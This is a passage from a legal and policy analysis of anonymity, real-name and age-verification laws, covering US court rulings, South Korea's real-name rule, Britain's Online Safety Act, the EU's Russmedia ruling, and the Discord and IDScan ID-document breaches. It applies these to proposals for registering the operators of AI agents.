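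Those users also have trouble getting into court. In its July decision the Fifth Circuit held that students and other users could not challenge the filtering and advertising rules, because the law regulates platforms and the users had not shown that the platforms' response would injure them. Feeling less free to speak does not count as an injury without an objective basis. The court did not apply this holding to age checks. Injury should be easier to show there, because an adult who has to show a passport before posting doesn't have to guess how the platform will respond.

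### Leaflets, permits and the right to withhold a name

In *Talley v. California* (1960), a case about handbills, the Supreme Court first answered whether requiring a name can itself violate the First Amendment. Manuel Talley had distributed handbills in Los Angeles urging a boycott of businesses that he accused of discriminating in employment. A city ordinance required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. The Court struck down the ordinance, reasoning that identification and the fear of reprisal could deter peaceful discussion of important matters. The city said it wanted to trace fraud and libel, but the ordinance covered all handbills. The Court left open whether a narrower one would be valid.

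Margaret McIntyre distributed leaflets opposing a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law requiring names on election literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court ruled for her by seven votes to two, holding that freedom of speech includes an author's choice to remain anonymous. It accepted that people may want anonymity because they fear retaliation or value their privacy. Ohio could punish false statements directly, so it did not need everyone's name in advance. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability. Thomas, who later wrote *Paxton*, voted for McIntyre because he believed the founding generation understood press freedom to protect anonymous political writing.

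In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), Jehovah's Witnesses challenged a village, also in Ohio, that required people going door to door for a cause to give their names to the mayor's office, get a permit and show it on request. The permit was free and the mayor issued it routinely, but the Court struck down the requirement as it applied to religious and political canvassing and handing out handbills. People who wanted to support an unpopular cause would have to put their names on file, and nobody could spontaneously go and talk to the neighbours about a cause. The justices also doubted that the rule would stop criminals, who could knock without a permit or register under a false name. But they suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have fitted the village's aim of preventing fraud.

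Age checks differ from all three cases. A law requiring names on leaflets reveals the name to every reader, while an age check may reveal it only to a contractor, or to nobody. *Watchtower* comes closest, because canvassers had to identify themselves to an authority before speaking, even if the residents they visited never learned their names.

### Judge Rosenbaum's dissent and the states' reply

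Judge Robin Rosenbaum relied on *McIntyre* in her dissent from the Florida stay. The state's regulations protect a platform from penalties if it checks the age of "all who access" it. That phrase covers adults and, in her reading, possibly people outside Florida. She acknowledged that a pop-up asking for a user's age might be enough. But she thought platforms would more likely ask for a name, address and telephone number, or a government document, so that users would in practice have to identify themselves to prove their age.

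She said this matters more here than it did in *Paxton*. People use social media to argue about politics and religion, and anonymous political argument in America goes back to the *Federalist Papers*. Florida's law also lets state officials share what they collect in an investigation with other government bodies, and it sets no date for destroying the records. She asked what would prevent investigators from telling the immigration authorities if they identified an international student whose account criticises the Trump administration. She wrote that the burden may be modest for people whose opinions state officials like, but it is heavy for everybody else. She added that platforms have their own right at stake, because letting people post under pseudonyms encourages certain kinds of discussion.

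The records are the strongest part of her argument, because they involve the government directly and don't depend on a company misbehaving. Her inference that checking a user's age reveals their identity is weaker, because a platform might use one of the double-blind systems that tell it only whether a user is old enough. Florida's regulations accept "anonymous age verification" by an independent company.

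The states' first reply to arguments like hers is that their laws regulate accounts and contracts, and affect speech only incidentally. The Georgia Attorney General described SB 351 as a rule about minors contracting with corporations, and the Iowa Attorney General (2025) made the same argument in a brief. Branch rejected the contract argument in Florida, and Clay did so in Ohio, because a law about contracts can still restrict speech. The argument also does little to justify checking adults, since the state has no similar reason to supervise their contracts. Clay accepted Ohio's suggestion that a platform could avoid the law by no longer requiring contracts, but Facebook gets its permission to display people's posts from its contract with them.

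The second reply, that platforms may choose among methods, deserves more weight, because a platform that wanted to protect anonymity could do so. But the platform makes that choice, so a user who wants to stay anonymous has to accept whatever system it buys, and a company facing penalties of $50,000 per violation has a reason to collect more evidence than it needs. The trial judge in Georgia found the phrase that gives platforms this choice, "commercially reasonable," too vague for them to know which checks would satisfy the law. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on that point because NetChoice had never argued it, so another challenger still could.

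No appeals court in these four states' cases has decided that losing anonymity is itself the constitutional injury. Branch counted a burden on adults without discussing *McIntyre*, and Clay's opinion focused on platforms and children. In Georgia, NetChoice argued the point directly, but the court ruled against it for lack of evidence. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the Louisiana appeal, cites appeals rulings from 2004 and 2008 that came closer, treating users' reluctance to identify themselves as one reason to strike down age-check laws. Those laws concerned sexual material, and the Supreme Court has since upheld a law of that kind in *Paxton*.

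### Applying these rulings to agents

A legislature that wants intermediate scrutiny for an agent law could follow Florida's drafting and define agents only by how they work. An exception for news-gathering agents would help journalists, but on Clay's reasoning it might make the whole law content-based.

The inventory requirement that defeated NetChoice would be harder to meet for agents. A social network has a few main functions, while Ana's agent might buy a ticket, read a clinic's website and post a complaint in one day. *Watchtower* suggests treating these activities differently. Requiring the agent to name Ana when it buys the ticket would resemble the commercial rule that the justices thought might survive, but requiring this when it posts the complaint would resemble the permit requirement they struck down.

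Ana might also have to sue for herself. Large agent providers could benefit from a rule that people running their own software can't afford to follow, so a court that shared Clay's concern about conflicts of interest might not let those companies sue on her behalf.

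## Laws that identify the speaker: South Korea, Britain and the European Union

South Korea's 2007 internet law was meant to establish who was posting, so it could not leave users anonymous as a well-designed age check can. Britain has since passed a milder law, and in December 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that online marketplaces must find out who is placing certain advertisements. These rules are closer than age checks to an identity mandate for AI agents, and the Korean law lasted long enough to produce results.

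### South Korea's real-name rule

Around 2005, anonymous posters in South Korea exposed the identities of several people and viciously abused them. Legislators responded in January 2007 by requiring large websites to verify their users' identities. The main source for what followed is the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of the 2012 ruling that struck down the requirement.

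JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) describes the rule as requiring people to use their real names in forums. The website had to be able to find out who had written a post, but readers might see only a nickname. This is close to identity escrow, with the website or its contractor holding the name. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, argued that the rule left anonymous expression intact because other users did not have to see real names.

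Websites could check people in person or by fax, but most relied on credit-rating agencies. These confirmed a user's name against a mobile number, a credit card or a resident registration number, the identity number the state gives each citizen. The website then had to keep the records until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if it was never deleted. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, then about $26,000.

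At first the rule applied to portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and to news sites with at least 200,000. It covered 35 websites in 2007 and 37 in 2008. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number rose to 153. The regulator left out blogs and social networks, which it regarded as private spaces.

There is little evidence that the rule reduced abuse. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) cites a study by the regulator in which malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and fell by only 0.9 percentage points the next year. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the rule caused that drop. It could also miss a larger effect on the few dozen sites that the rule then covered. But the regulator had the most reason to find an improvement, and the research it gave the Constitutional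 Court showed no significant fall in insulting or defamatory posts.

Users could also go elsewhere. In 2009 Google refused to verify YouTube users and turned off uploads and comments for people in South Korea. According to Global Voices, users could restore both by changing the country in their settings. The Constitutional Court found that the rule was driving users to foreign websites and putting Korean companies at a disadvantage, though it gave no figures. People were also moving to social networks on their phones, where the rule did not apply.

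Storing identity records put users at risk. In July 2011 SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, disclosed that hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names and resident registration numbers, and people had almost no way of changing their numbers at the time. The real-name rule was not the only reason the company had this data, since Korean websites had collected registration numbers for their own purposes before 2007. But the rule obliged large sites to keep identity records they might otherwise have deleted.

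### Why the Constitutional Court struck it down

Media Today, an online news publisher, challenged the rule, along with three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. The court unanimously ruled for them on 23 August 2012.

The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to pursue it. Someone who knows that the police can find them may hesitate to post a libel. The judges rejected the rule because they thought the state could achieve the same aim with less intrusion and that the harm outweighed the benefit.

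On the first point, the judges reasoned that investigators could already trace many offenders through their IP addresses. An offender could avoid being traced by using somebody else's computer, but could also get around the real-name rule by using somebody else's name and registration number. Victims could ask a website to remove or temporarily block a post, then seek compensation or a prosecution. The rule was also broader than its purpose required, because its wording covered people who only read a site, although the regulator applied it only to those who posted. The judges concluded that it put investigators' convenience first and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

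The court weighed the law's harms against its benefits. It gave anonymous speech a high constitutional value because it lets people without power criticise the majority and the state. Users who weren't sure what the law prohibited might decide not to post. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post even if they were willing to give their names. The judges also worried that the police would obtain the stored data and use it for other purposes. As for the benefits, the state had no good evidence that the law had reduced abuse.

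The court may have been too confident that people can be traced afterwards, since it cited no figures on how often investigators succeeded. Tracing may also work differently for agents, because an agent's IP address will often lead to a cloud company's data centre, and investigators would then depend on that company's customer records. Even so, tracing would burden only the people under investigation.

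The court has since allowed a narrower rule. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks for message boards run by public institutions, because it saw those boards as different from ordinary forums.

### Britain's optional check

Section 64 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires the largest online services to offer every adult user the option to verify their identity. The check may be "of any kind" and need not involve documents. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) stresses that users may decline and that the Act creates no general real-name policy.

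But declining has a consequence under section 15 of the Act, which requires the same services to offer adults a filter against unverified users. When someone turns it on, the service must stop unverified users from interacting with that person's posts and make that person less likely to see unverified users' posts. Ofcom, the communications regulator, says the filter is meant to let people avoid the abuse associated with anonymity.

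The filter puts pressure on people who would rather not verify. Suppose a nurse uses a pseudonym to criticise her hospital on a social network. If one user in twenty turns on the filter, she loses a few readers. If most do, she has to choose between her pseudonym and most of her audience, though no official has ordered her to identify herself. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing this choice. He is a lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia and is the Act's best-known challenger. The strength of the pressure depends on how many people use the filter, which nobody can know yet because the duty has not started.

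### Wikipedia's challenge

The verification duty applies to "Category 1" services. A service qualifies if it has more than 34 million monthly British users and a "content recommender system", an algorithm that affects which users' content other people see. The threshold drops to 7 million if the service also lets people forward or share posts. The government was aiming at sites where posts go viral. Wikipedia has about 26 million British users and some tools that might fit the definitions, such as a sorted list of new articles that volunteers use to find bad ones.

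In May 2025 the foundation and a volunteer editor, known in court as BLN, challenged the regulation that set these thresholds. They argued that the filter makes no sense for an encyclopedia. A social network can hide one person's posts and leave the others. On Wikipedia, 11 people wrote the first sentence of an article about Queen Elizabeth II, and removing the words of those who were unverified might leave half a sentence. The foundation said it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers to avoid the duties.

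BLN had made almost 140,000 edits and had received threats from websites that target Wikipedia's administrators. If verification became necessary, BLN would have to give the foundation a real name, which a hacker might steal, or stop doing some of the work that keeps articles accurate. The government did not contest this evidence.

In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025), the High Court rejected the foundation's challenge on 11 August. The judge found that the minister had considered Ofcom's research and could rationally adopt a broad rule, even if it covered some sites where content does not go viral. Officials had warned that exceptions might create loopholes, and the foundation had not offered a worked-out alternative.

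Johnson did not decide whether the duties would violate the right to free expression. Under British human rights law, only a victim of a violation can bring such a claim, and the foundation had not asked the court to rule that Wikipedia was in Category 1. It had told Ofcom that Wikipedia was not in Category 1, but told the judge that it probably was. Johnson thought Wikipedia's status should be clear before a court ruled on the consequences.

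He also suggested a compromise in which readers who turned on the filter would see only pages where every contributor to the current text had verified their identity. They would get a small part of the encyclopedia, but by choice. This might satisfy the half of section 15 that concerns what people see. As he acknowledged, it doesn't address the other half, which requires the service to keep unverified users from interacting with the content of users who turn on the filter. On Wikipedia, that interaction includes corrections. If a verified editor turned on the filter and added a false sentence to an article, the site might have to stop unverified volunteers from removing it.

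Johnson warned that his ruling did not give the government "a green light" to impose duties that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If the government imposed such duties, it would have to show that the interference was proportionate, and it might also have to change the thresholds or exempt some kinds of service.

### What has happened since

Ofcom postponed its list of Category 1 services to mid-2026. Figueiredo (2025), in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan*, reports that the Wikipedia case had led Ofcom to reconsider its approach to proportionality. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published on 10 July 2026, lists 11 services in Category 1, including TikTok, Reddit, WhatsApp and X. Wikipedia appears only on a list of "emerging" services, which have no additional duties.

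Wikipedia easily exceeds the threshold of 7 million users, so Ofcom must have found that it lacked a qualifying recommender system or sharing function. Ofcom had not yet published its reasons in July, when it said in its *FAQs* (2026) that it would publish the decisions in the coming months. Bradley-Schmieg attributes the outcome to "a novel reading of the law" and worries that Ofcom could change its mind. The decision was based on how Wikipedia sorts and shares articles, so it does not protect the anonymous users of the 11 listed services.

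Ofcom also published draft rules for the identity checks and took comments on them until 2 October. According to Wiggin (2026), a law firm, the draft does not specify which facts about a user a service should check, or how. A service might therefore confirm that an account belongs to a real person without learning their name, which would be much better for the nurse. But if a check establishes less, people using the filter learn less about who they are dealing with. If a prepaid phone number were enough to verify an account, someone intent on abuse could buy another number.

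### Russmedia and the false advertisement

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian online marketplace. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online. The woman sued Russmedia. The first court awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the award because Russmedia only hosted what its users wrote. A third court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret European law.

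On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Russmedia was a "controller" of the woman's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which made it responsible for publishing the data lawfully (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). The legal scholar Lorna Woods sets out the court's reasons in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025). Russmedia's terms of use allowed it to copy, change and pass on advertisements for its own purposes. It also decided how to present them and let people place them anonymously.

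Claims about someone's sex life are "sensitive" data under the GDPR, whether or not they are true, and publishing them generally requires that person's explicit consent. A marketplace must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can prove consent or another legal exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. The EU rules that shield hosting companies from liability for their users' content do not excuse the marketplace from these duties.

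The identity check was less surprising than the rest of the ruling. Kroet (2025) reported in February that the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought marketplaces should not be liable for the content of advertisements but should verify who places them.

In *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, the law firm Bird & Bird reads the ruling as requiring the marketplace to collect the advertiser's identity and refuse the advertisement if it can't verify it. But the marketplace mainly needs to know whether the advertiser is the woman in the photographs, and it might find that out without her name. In this case, sending a code to the telephone number in the advertisement would probably have exposed the fraud. Woods and Bird & Bird note that the required level of verification remains uncertain, so a cautious company may ask for a passport.

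The ruling's reach is also uncertain. heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* gives the example of an insulting comment that names its target and mentions that person's political views, which are also sensitive data. If the same reasoning applies, a website would have to find the comment before publication and check who wrote it. Woods agrees that many other services have similar terms of use and allow anonymous posts, but notes that the court relied on the particular facts and that its ruling does not bind British courts. The broad reading would require websites to scan nearly everything people post, since they can't otherwise know which posts contain sensitive data. The court said this was not the "general monitoring" that EU law forbids, but did not explain why.

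### What each court weighed

The Korean and European courts disagree about whether removing a harmful post is enough. The Korean court thought that removal, followed by compensation or prosecution, would protect victims sufficiently. Russmedia removed the advertisement as quickly as anyone could reasonably expect, but the woman still could not get it off the internet. Her case strongly supports checking some posts in advance, but offers less support for the Korean rule, which applied to every post on a covered site, including restaurant reviews and complaints about the government.

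The two courts also used data protection to support opposite conclusions. The Korean judges objected to identity checks partly because websites would have to store the results, whereas the Court of Justice justified identifying one person as a way to protect another's data. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-492/23* collects the passages that refer to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they cite the rights to private life and data protection but not freedom of expression. In one of them, the court treats anonymous advertising as making a violation more likely. That is understandable in a case about a malicious advertisement, but some people have good reasons to advertise anonymously, including people who really do sell sexual services.

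The British judge took anonymity more seriously than that, and called BLN's reasons for wanting it "detailed and compelling". But he ruled before the duty had begun, and the claim was mostly about how a minister had chosen some thresholds. The Korean judges had five years of experience with their law, and its lack of results counted against the state. A court that reviews an agent law before it takes effect will be closer to the British judge's position, and may have to rely on predictions about how many people will stop speaking and how much abuse will stop.

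American courts usually apply a milder test to a law that covers all speech regardless of content, but the Korean court found the rule excessive partly because it applied regardless of content. A requirement that every agent identify its operator before posting anything would be vulnerable to the same objection, while a requirement limited to posts that could do lasting damage to someone would be easier to defend.

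A law modelled on Britain's filter could let agents remain unverified but require large platforms to offer users a way to block unverified agents. Human users would lose little, and many would probably turn the filter on. Ana could still send an unverified agent to post her complaint about the trains, but few people might see it. If the platform accepted a credential showing only that some real person was responsible for the agent, she could withhold her name and still reach users who had turned the filter on.

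Under *Russmedia*, some of Ana's posts would need a closer link to her. If her agent placed an advertisement for a flatmate that included her telephone number and mentioned that she has diabetes, the marketplace would have to check that the advertiser is Ana or has her consent, because health information is sensitive data. Knowing which company built the agent would not establish this, because a stranger could use the same product to post the same advertisement. A delegation credential could help if it showed that the person who authorised the agent also controls the telephone number in the advertisement.

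## The Discord breach and other leaks of identity documents

When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks in June 2025, Justice Thomas reasoned that websites and their contractors have every incentive to assure visitors of their privacy. About three months later, the messaging platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had gained access to photographs of its users' identity documents. Discord had promised to delete what people submitted for its age checks, but these photographs came from users who had appealed decisions about their age.

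### How Discord came to hold the documents

Discord began checking ages in Australia in September 2025. Users could take a video selfie, or scan a passport, driving licence or other document and add a photograph of themselves. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, Discord said it would ensure the data was "deleted directly after" use. Anyone who failed the check could ask Discord's trust and safety team for a review, which an outside contractor handled. Documents submitted for review went into Discord's customer-service system, where the deletion promise did not protect them.

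Discord announced the breach on 3 October and at first spoke of a "small number" of documents. Its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), dated 9 October, said the intruder might have seen the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. The customer-service system also held names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff. A thief could therefore match a passport to a Discord username, which is especially bad for someone who uses a pseudonym.

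Australia's privacy regulator told Information Age that the breach had compromised the personal information of 68,000 Australians. The publication assumed these were nearly all of the 70,000, but the regulator may have been counting everyone who lost any personal data, not only people whose document photographs were exposed. If the publication is right, most of the documents probably reached the support desk within weeks of the first Australian checks.

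The hackers claimed to have taken much more. According to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*, they said they spent 58 hours inside the system and took 2.1 million photographs of documents and data on 5.5 million users. A Discord spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the circulating figures were wrong and part of an attempt to extort money. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate the breach, and Discord had a reason to play it down. The Australian figure fits Discord's count, but the regulator may have got it from Discord.

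### The dispute over the contractor

Discord said the attackers had breached 5CA, the company that supplied its support staff, and not Discord itself. 5CA denied that anyone had hacked it. Its *Holding statement regarding Security Incident* said that "human error" by one employee had apparently given the attackers access to its client's ticketing system, the software that stores customers' requests for help. 5CA suspended the employee and could not say for certain whether that person had worked with the attackers.

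Most of these claims are compatible. An intruder could have used one worker's access to enter Discord's ticketing system without breaking into 5CA's own computers, and the hackers said they had used a support agent's account. The companies' accounts conflict over the documents, because Discord said its contractor used the photographs to review age appeals, while 5CA said it does not handle identity documents for any client. 5CA may have meant that its workers only viewed the documents on Discord's system and that it stored none. Either way, a user who sent in a passport would have struggled to know which company was responsible for it.

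Discord stopped working with the contractor and notified data protection authorities. On 7 October 2025 Jacqueline Uceta filed a proposed class action, *Uceta v. Discord, Inc* (2025), in a California federal court. Uceta accuses Discord of failing to secure its customer-service provider, according to Gocher's summary of the complaint in *Class Action Claims Discord Failed to Prevent Data Breach*. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public ruling in the case and no announced penalty from any regulator.

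Florida sued Discord in October 2026 over child safety rather than the leak of identity documents. *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the state alleges negligence and deceptive practices over the company's child-safety claims and age verification. A platform like Discord can be sued both for losing users' proof of age and over how well it protects children, and the second risk gives it a reason to ask for more proof.

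### Following a document through a check

Suppose Ben, a 19-year-old in Sydney who looks younger, fails a face scan and has to send a photograph of his passport. The table shows a typical route for that photograph, including an appeal like those at Discord.

| Who handles the data | What they have | Can they link Ben's name to his visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | His passport and his phone | Yes, but he knows both already |
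| The site | His account, his IP address and a yes or no | Not from the check alone, though the account may carry his name |
| The verification company | His passport, his face and the name of the site that asked | Yes, to the site, though not necessarily to the page |
| The support desk | His passport, attached to a message from his account | Yes, to a particular username |
| The archive | Copies from earlier steps, often with the time | Yes, for as long as the copies exist, and so can anyone who steals them |

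Most systems now in use depend on trust in the middle of this route. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, examines the usual arrangement, in which a site hires a separate verification company. Nothing technical stops the two companies from comparing records to match Ben's identity with his activity, and he cannot find out if they do.

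How much Ben has to entrust to the company depends on the method. If the company's server estimates his age from his face, he doesn't have to send a document, but the company receives an image of his face and may be able to identify him from it. If the company searches commercial records, he has to supply his name or a substitute such as an email address. A check through his bank hides his name from the company, but the bank learns that he took an age check.

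Rescorla and colleagues find two designs that avoid this dependence. Ben's phone can establish his age and block restricted material itself, or it can prove his age with a zero-knowledge proof based on a government ID. Neither design reveals his identity to the site or a verification company, although the first still requires him to prove his age to the maker of the phone or its software. An ordinary digital ID can also reveal only that he is old enough, but its issuer could help someone link his visits. The more private systems were not widely deployed as of January 2026.

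They also find that no single method works for everyone, so services often use a "waterfall", which starts with an easy method and asks anyone who fails it for a document. The digital-rights group EFF similarly complains that people often can't challenge a face estimate without handing over a document. A service that advertises a quick face scan can still build up a collection of passports belonging to adults who look young. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users choose the most private method available to them, instead of sending everyone through the methods in a fixed order.

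### Car-hire desks and cannabis shops

The largest recent leak came from IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs, mostly in person, for car-hire firms, entertainment venues and cannabis shops. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on 1 September 2026 that a criminal website called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences (Krebs (2026), in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*).

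Krebs traced the source partly through his own licence, which the seller had posted as a free sample. The scan's timestamp matched a day in June 2025 when he had flown to a family funeral. His mother's scan was timestamped a few seconds apart from his, and they had handed their licences to a Hertz car-hire desk together. Zach Edwards, a security researcher, found that his scan dated from a trip to Las Vegas, where the only business he was sure had scanned his licence was a cannabis shop whose owner used IDScan.

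IDScan said in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) that the intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September 2026. Krebs's scan was at least nine months old by that April. If the company's dates are right, the scan was still in storage long after the desk needed it. The intruder may instead have got in earlier than IDScan believes, since the people behind Nexus claimed to have been copying data for more than a year.

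The number of victims is also unclear. Whittaker (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that IDScan gave the Illinois attorney general a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. This is far below the number of scans for sale, although one person may have had a licence scanned many times. IDScan also said it had not seen all the stolen data because full access required payment.

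IDScan's own documentation showed that it kept every record by default and that only customers on its more expensive plans could limit how long it stored images (Krebs, 2026, *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*). Craig Keefner, an analyst at a trade group that follows the industry, blamed a common habit of archiving each scan when the shop only needs a yes or no. The group examined 26 vendors and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images of IDs.

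Only some of these scans were made because of a law. A car-hire firm has its own reasons to check who is renting its cars. Illinois requires cannabis shops to put every customer's ID through an electronic scanner, and it sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the image. If an Illinois customer's licence was in the stolen data, the state had required the scan but not its storage. South Korea's real-name law went further by obliging large sites to keep identity records. The Discord case falls somewhere between a mandate and a free choice. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s did not itself require Discord's checks, because it began in December 2025, after the breach, and did not initially cover Discord. But Discord introduced the checks while governments were demanding more of them, and it may have acted partly for that reason.

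This makes it hard to blame the leaks on age-verification laws alone. Krebs's licence would still have been in IDScan's archive if every such law had been repealed. But a mandate makes more people hand over documents, including people who would otherwise have gone without the service, so a legislature that requires a check has a stronger duty to specify what happens to those documents.

Keefner thinks legislatures have mostly neglected that duty. But Corby, who represents age-verification companies, told the FTC workshop that US state laws invariably require deletion. Texas law does forbid pornography sites and their contractors to keep identifying information, and Keefner cites a similar Arizona law. He is more convincing about shops, which provide some of his best examples. Corby's claim seems wrong at least for cannabis customers in Illinois.

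Victims filed several class actions against IDScan in September 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*). On 23 November, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other verification companies to ask how they secure, share and retain data.

### Would deletion, certification or checks on the phone have helped?

The industry's best answer to these leaks is that a company can't leak documents it doesn't keep. Keefner makes this argument about ID-checking kiosks, and IDScan already sold a setting that stored nothing from each scan. Discord promised similar protection by deleting documents, but the promise covered only the original check. A useful rule would have to apply to every copy, including those attached to support tickets.

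Even that rule would have had limits at Discord. A person reviewing an appeal needs to see the document, so it has to be kept until the review is over. If most of the photographs arrived within a few weeks, deleting them after a month might have saved few of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord later ran a test with the verification company Persona in which data could be stored for up to seven days. This is much better than keeping data indefinitely, but an intruder with 58 hours of access could still copy everything from the previous week. An intruder who stays longer can also copy new documents as they arrive, before they are deleted. Krebs saw nearly 400,000 new licence records appear on Nexus in a single day.

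Certification would probably have helped less. 5CA said its security management was "aligned with" ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, which is a weaker claim than holding a certificate. It also listed multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and training against bribery. These sensible precautions may well have protected 5CA's other clients, but they did not stop somebody from using one employee's access to enter Discord's system, and 5CA said its later review found no weaknesses in its own security. An auditor who certifies one company may also never examine the next company that handles the document.

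Processing on the device is the strongest of the three answers, provided it covers people who fail the first check. If a phone estimates Ben's age and no image of his face leaves it, nobody can steal that image from a server. But if the phone wrongly rejects him and he can appeal only by emailing his passport to a support desk, the passport could be stolen as the Discord users' documents were. Checking a digital ID on the phone instead would avoid this risk for people who have one. The European Union's age-check app is an attempt to build such a system. Some people will still need human help, and a service could let them show a document on a live call without recording it. That would cost more than an email queue, and the person checking the document could still misuse what they saw.

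### What a register of agents would have to keep

A register of the people who operate AI agents could not delete its evidence as an age checker can, because it would exist so that someone could find the operator after an agent has caused harm. It would have to keep the operator's name for as long as anyone might need to trace the agent, and somebody would have to keep a record of what the agent did.

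Suppose a state gives Ana a registration number, and her agent shows it to every site it uses. A ticket seller stores the number with her journey to Boston, a clinic with her question about an illness, and a newspaper with her complaint about the trains. None of them knows her name. A thief who steals the state's register of names and numbers, and who can also get these records, can attach her name to all three, even if the records leaked years before the register was stolen.

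The timestamps in the IDScan data are a small example of this. Each one connected a named person to a particular time, and Krebs could work out where many of the scans came from by comparing them with travel records. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a letter in which members of Congress warned that hostile governments are getting better at working out what Americans do from commercial records tied to their official IDs. A licence scan usually records one visit, but an agent might make hundreds in a week, and Ana could not replace a leaked history of those visits as she could a stolen licence.

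A state could reduce the danger by giving Ana a different number for each site, so that the sites could not combine their records without the register. But the register would still connect all the numbers to her. Sites could also delete their logs after a month, but then someone who discovered a fraud in the second month might be unable to trace the agent responsible.

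## Evasion of age checks in Britain, Australia and the US states

Leaks like Discord's give adults a reason to avoid age checks, and children have other reasons. News reports tend to use "evasion" for three different problems. A 15-year-old may get past a check, which means the check has failed. An adult may refuse to upload a passport and either give up on the site or disguise his location, which is a drawback of the law even when its checks work perfectly. Visitors of any age may switch to a website that ignores the law, which is mostly an enforcement problem.

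### What VPN and search figures leave out

The best-known statistic concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a person appear to be somewhere else by routing their traffic through a server there. On 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring a wide range of services to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) estimates that VPN apps had about 1.2 million daily users in Britain before that date and about 2.2 million afterwards. Such estimates vary with the data supplier. Earlier Ofcom figures, reported in The Guardian's *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks*, started from 650,000. Data from Ofcom's previous supplier also showed use falling after an initial peak, while the newer data shows it staying high.

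Neither series shows why people turned on a VPN. The user could be a child, an adult who distrusts age checks or someone protecting a laptop in a café. In a survey in March 2026, a quarter of British children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom that they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% said they had done so to reach material or features meant for older people. Some children were probably reluctant to admit this. Downloads are an even worse guide, because people install apps they never use, and anyone who already had a VPN doesn't need to download one. People who switch to a site without checks don't need a VPN, so they don't appear in these figures.

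Search data has similar problems. In *Age verification and public adaptation*, Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in US states that had passed age-verification laws for pornography. They registered their method in advance and compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other states chosen to match its searches before the law. Over three months, searches for a large site that did not comply with the laws rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

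This is good evidence that the laws changed what people looked for. But Google publishes relative search interest, not the number of searches, so a 48.1% rise could represent many people or few. Google also locates searchers by their internet address. If a Texan connects to a VPN server in another state and searches for Pornhub, the search disappears from the Texas figures and looks like a loss of interest. The data also doesn't include anyone's age.

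### Where American adults went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by using a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had let the company Comscore track their devices. The software recorded website visits even when a VPN was on, and Comscore knew where each person lived. The data covers 2022 to 2024, when states were passing their laws one after another. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from nearly every state with a law. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Brown and colleagues compared browsing before and after each block with browsing in states where Pornhub was still available.

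| What happened to every 100 hours spent at the 25 largest sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued at restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

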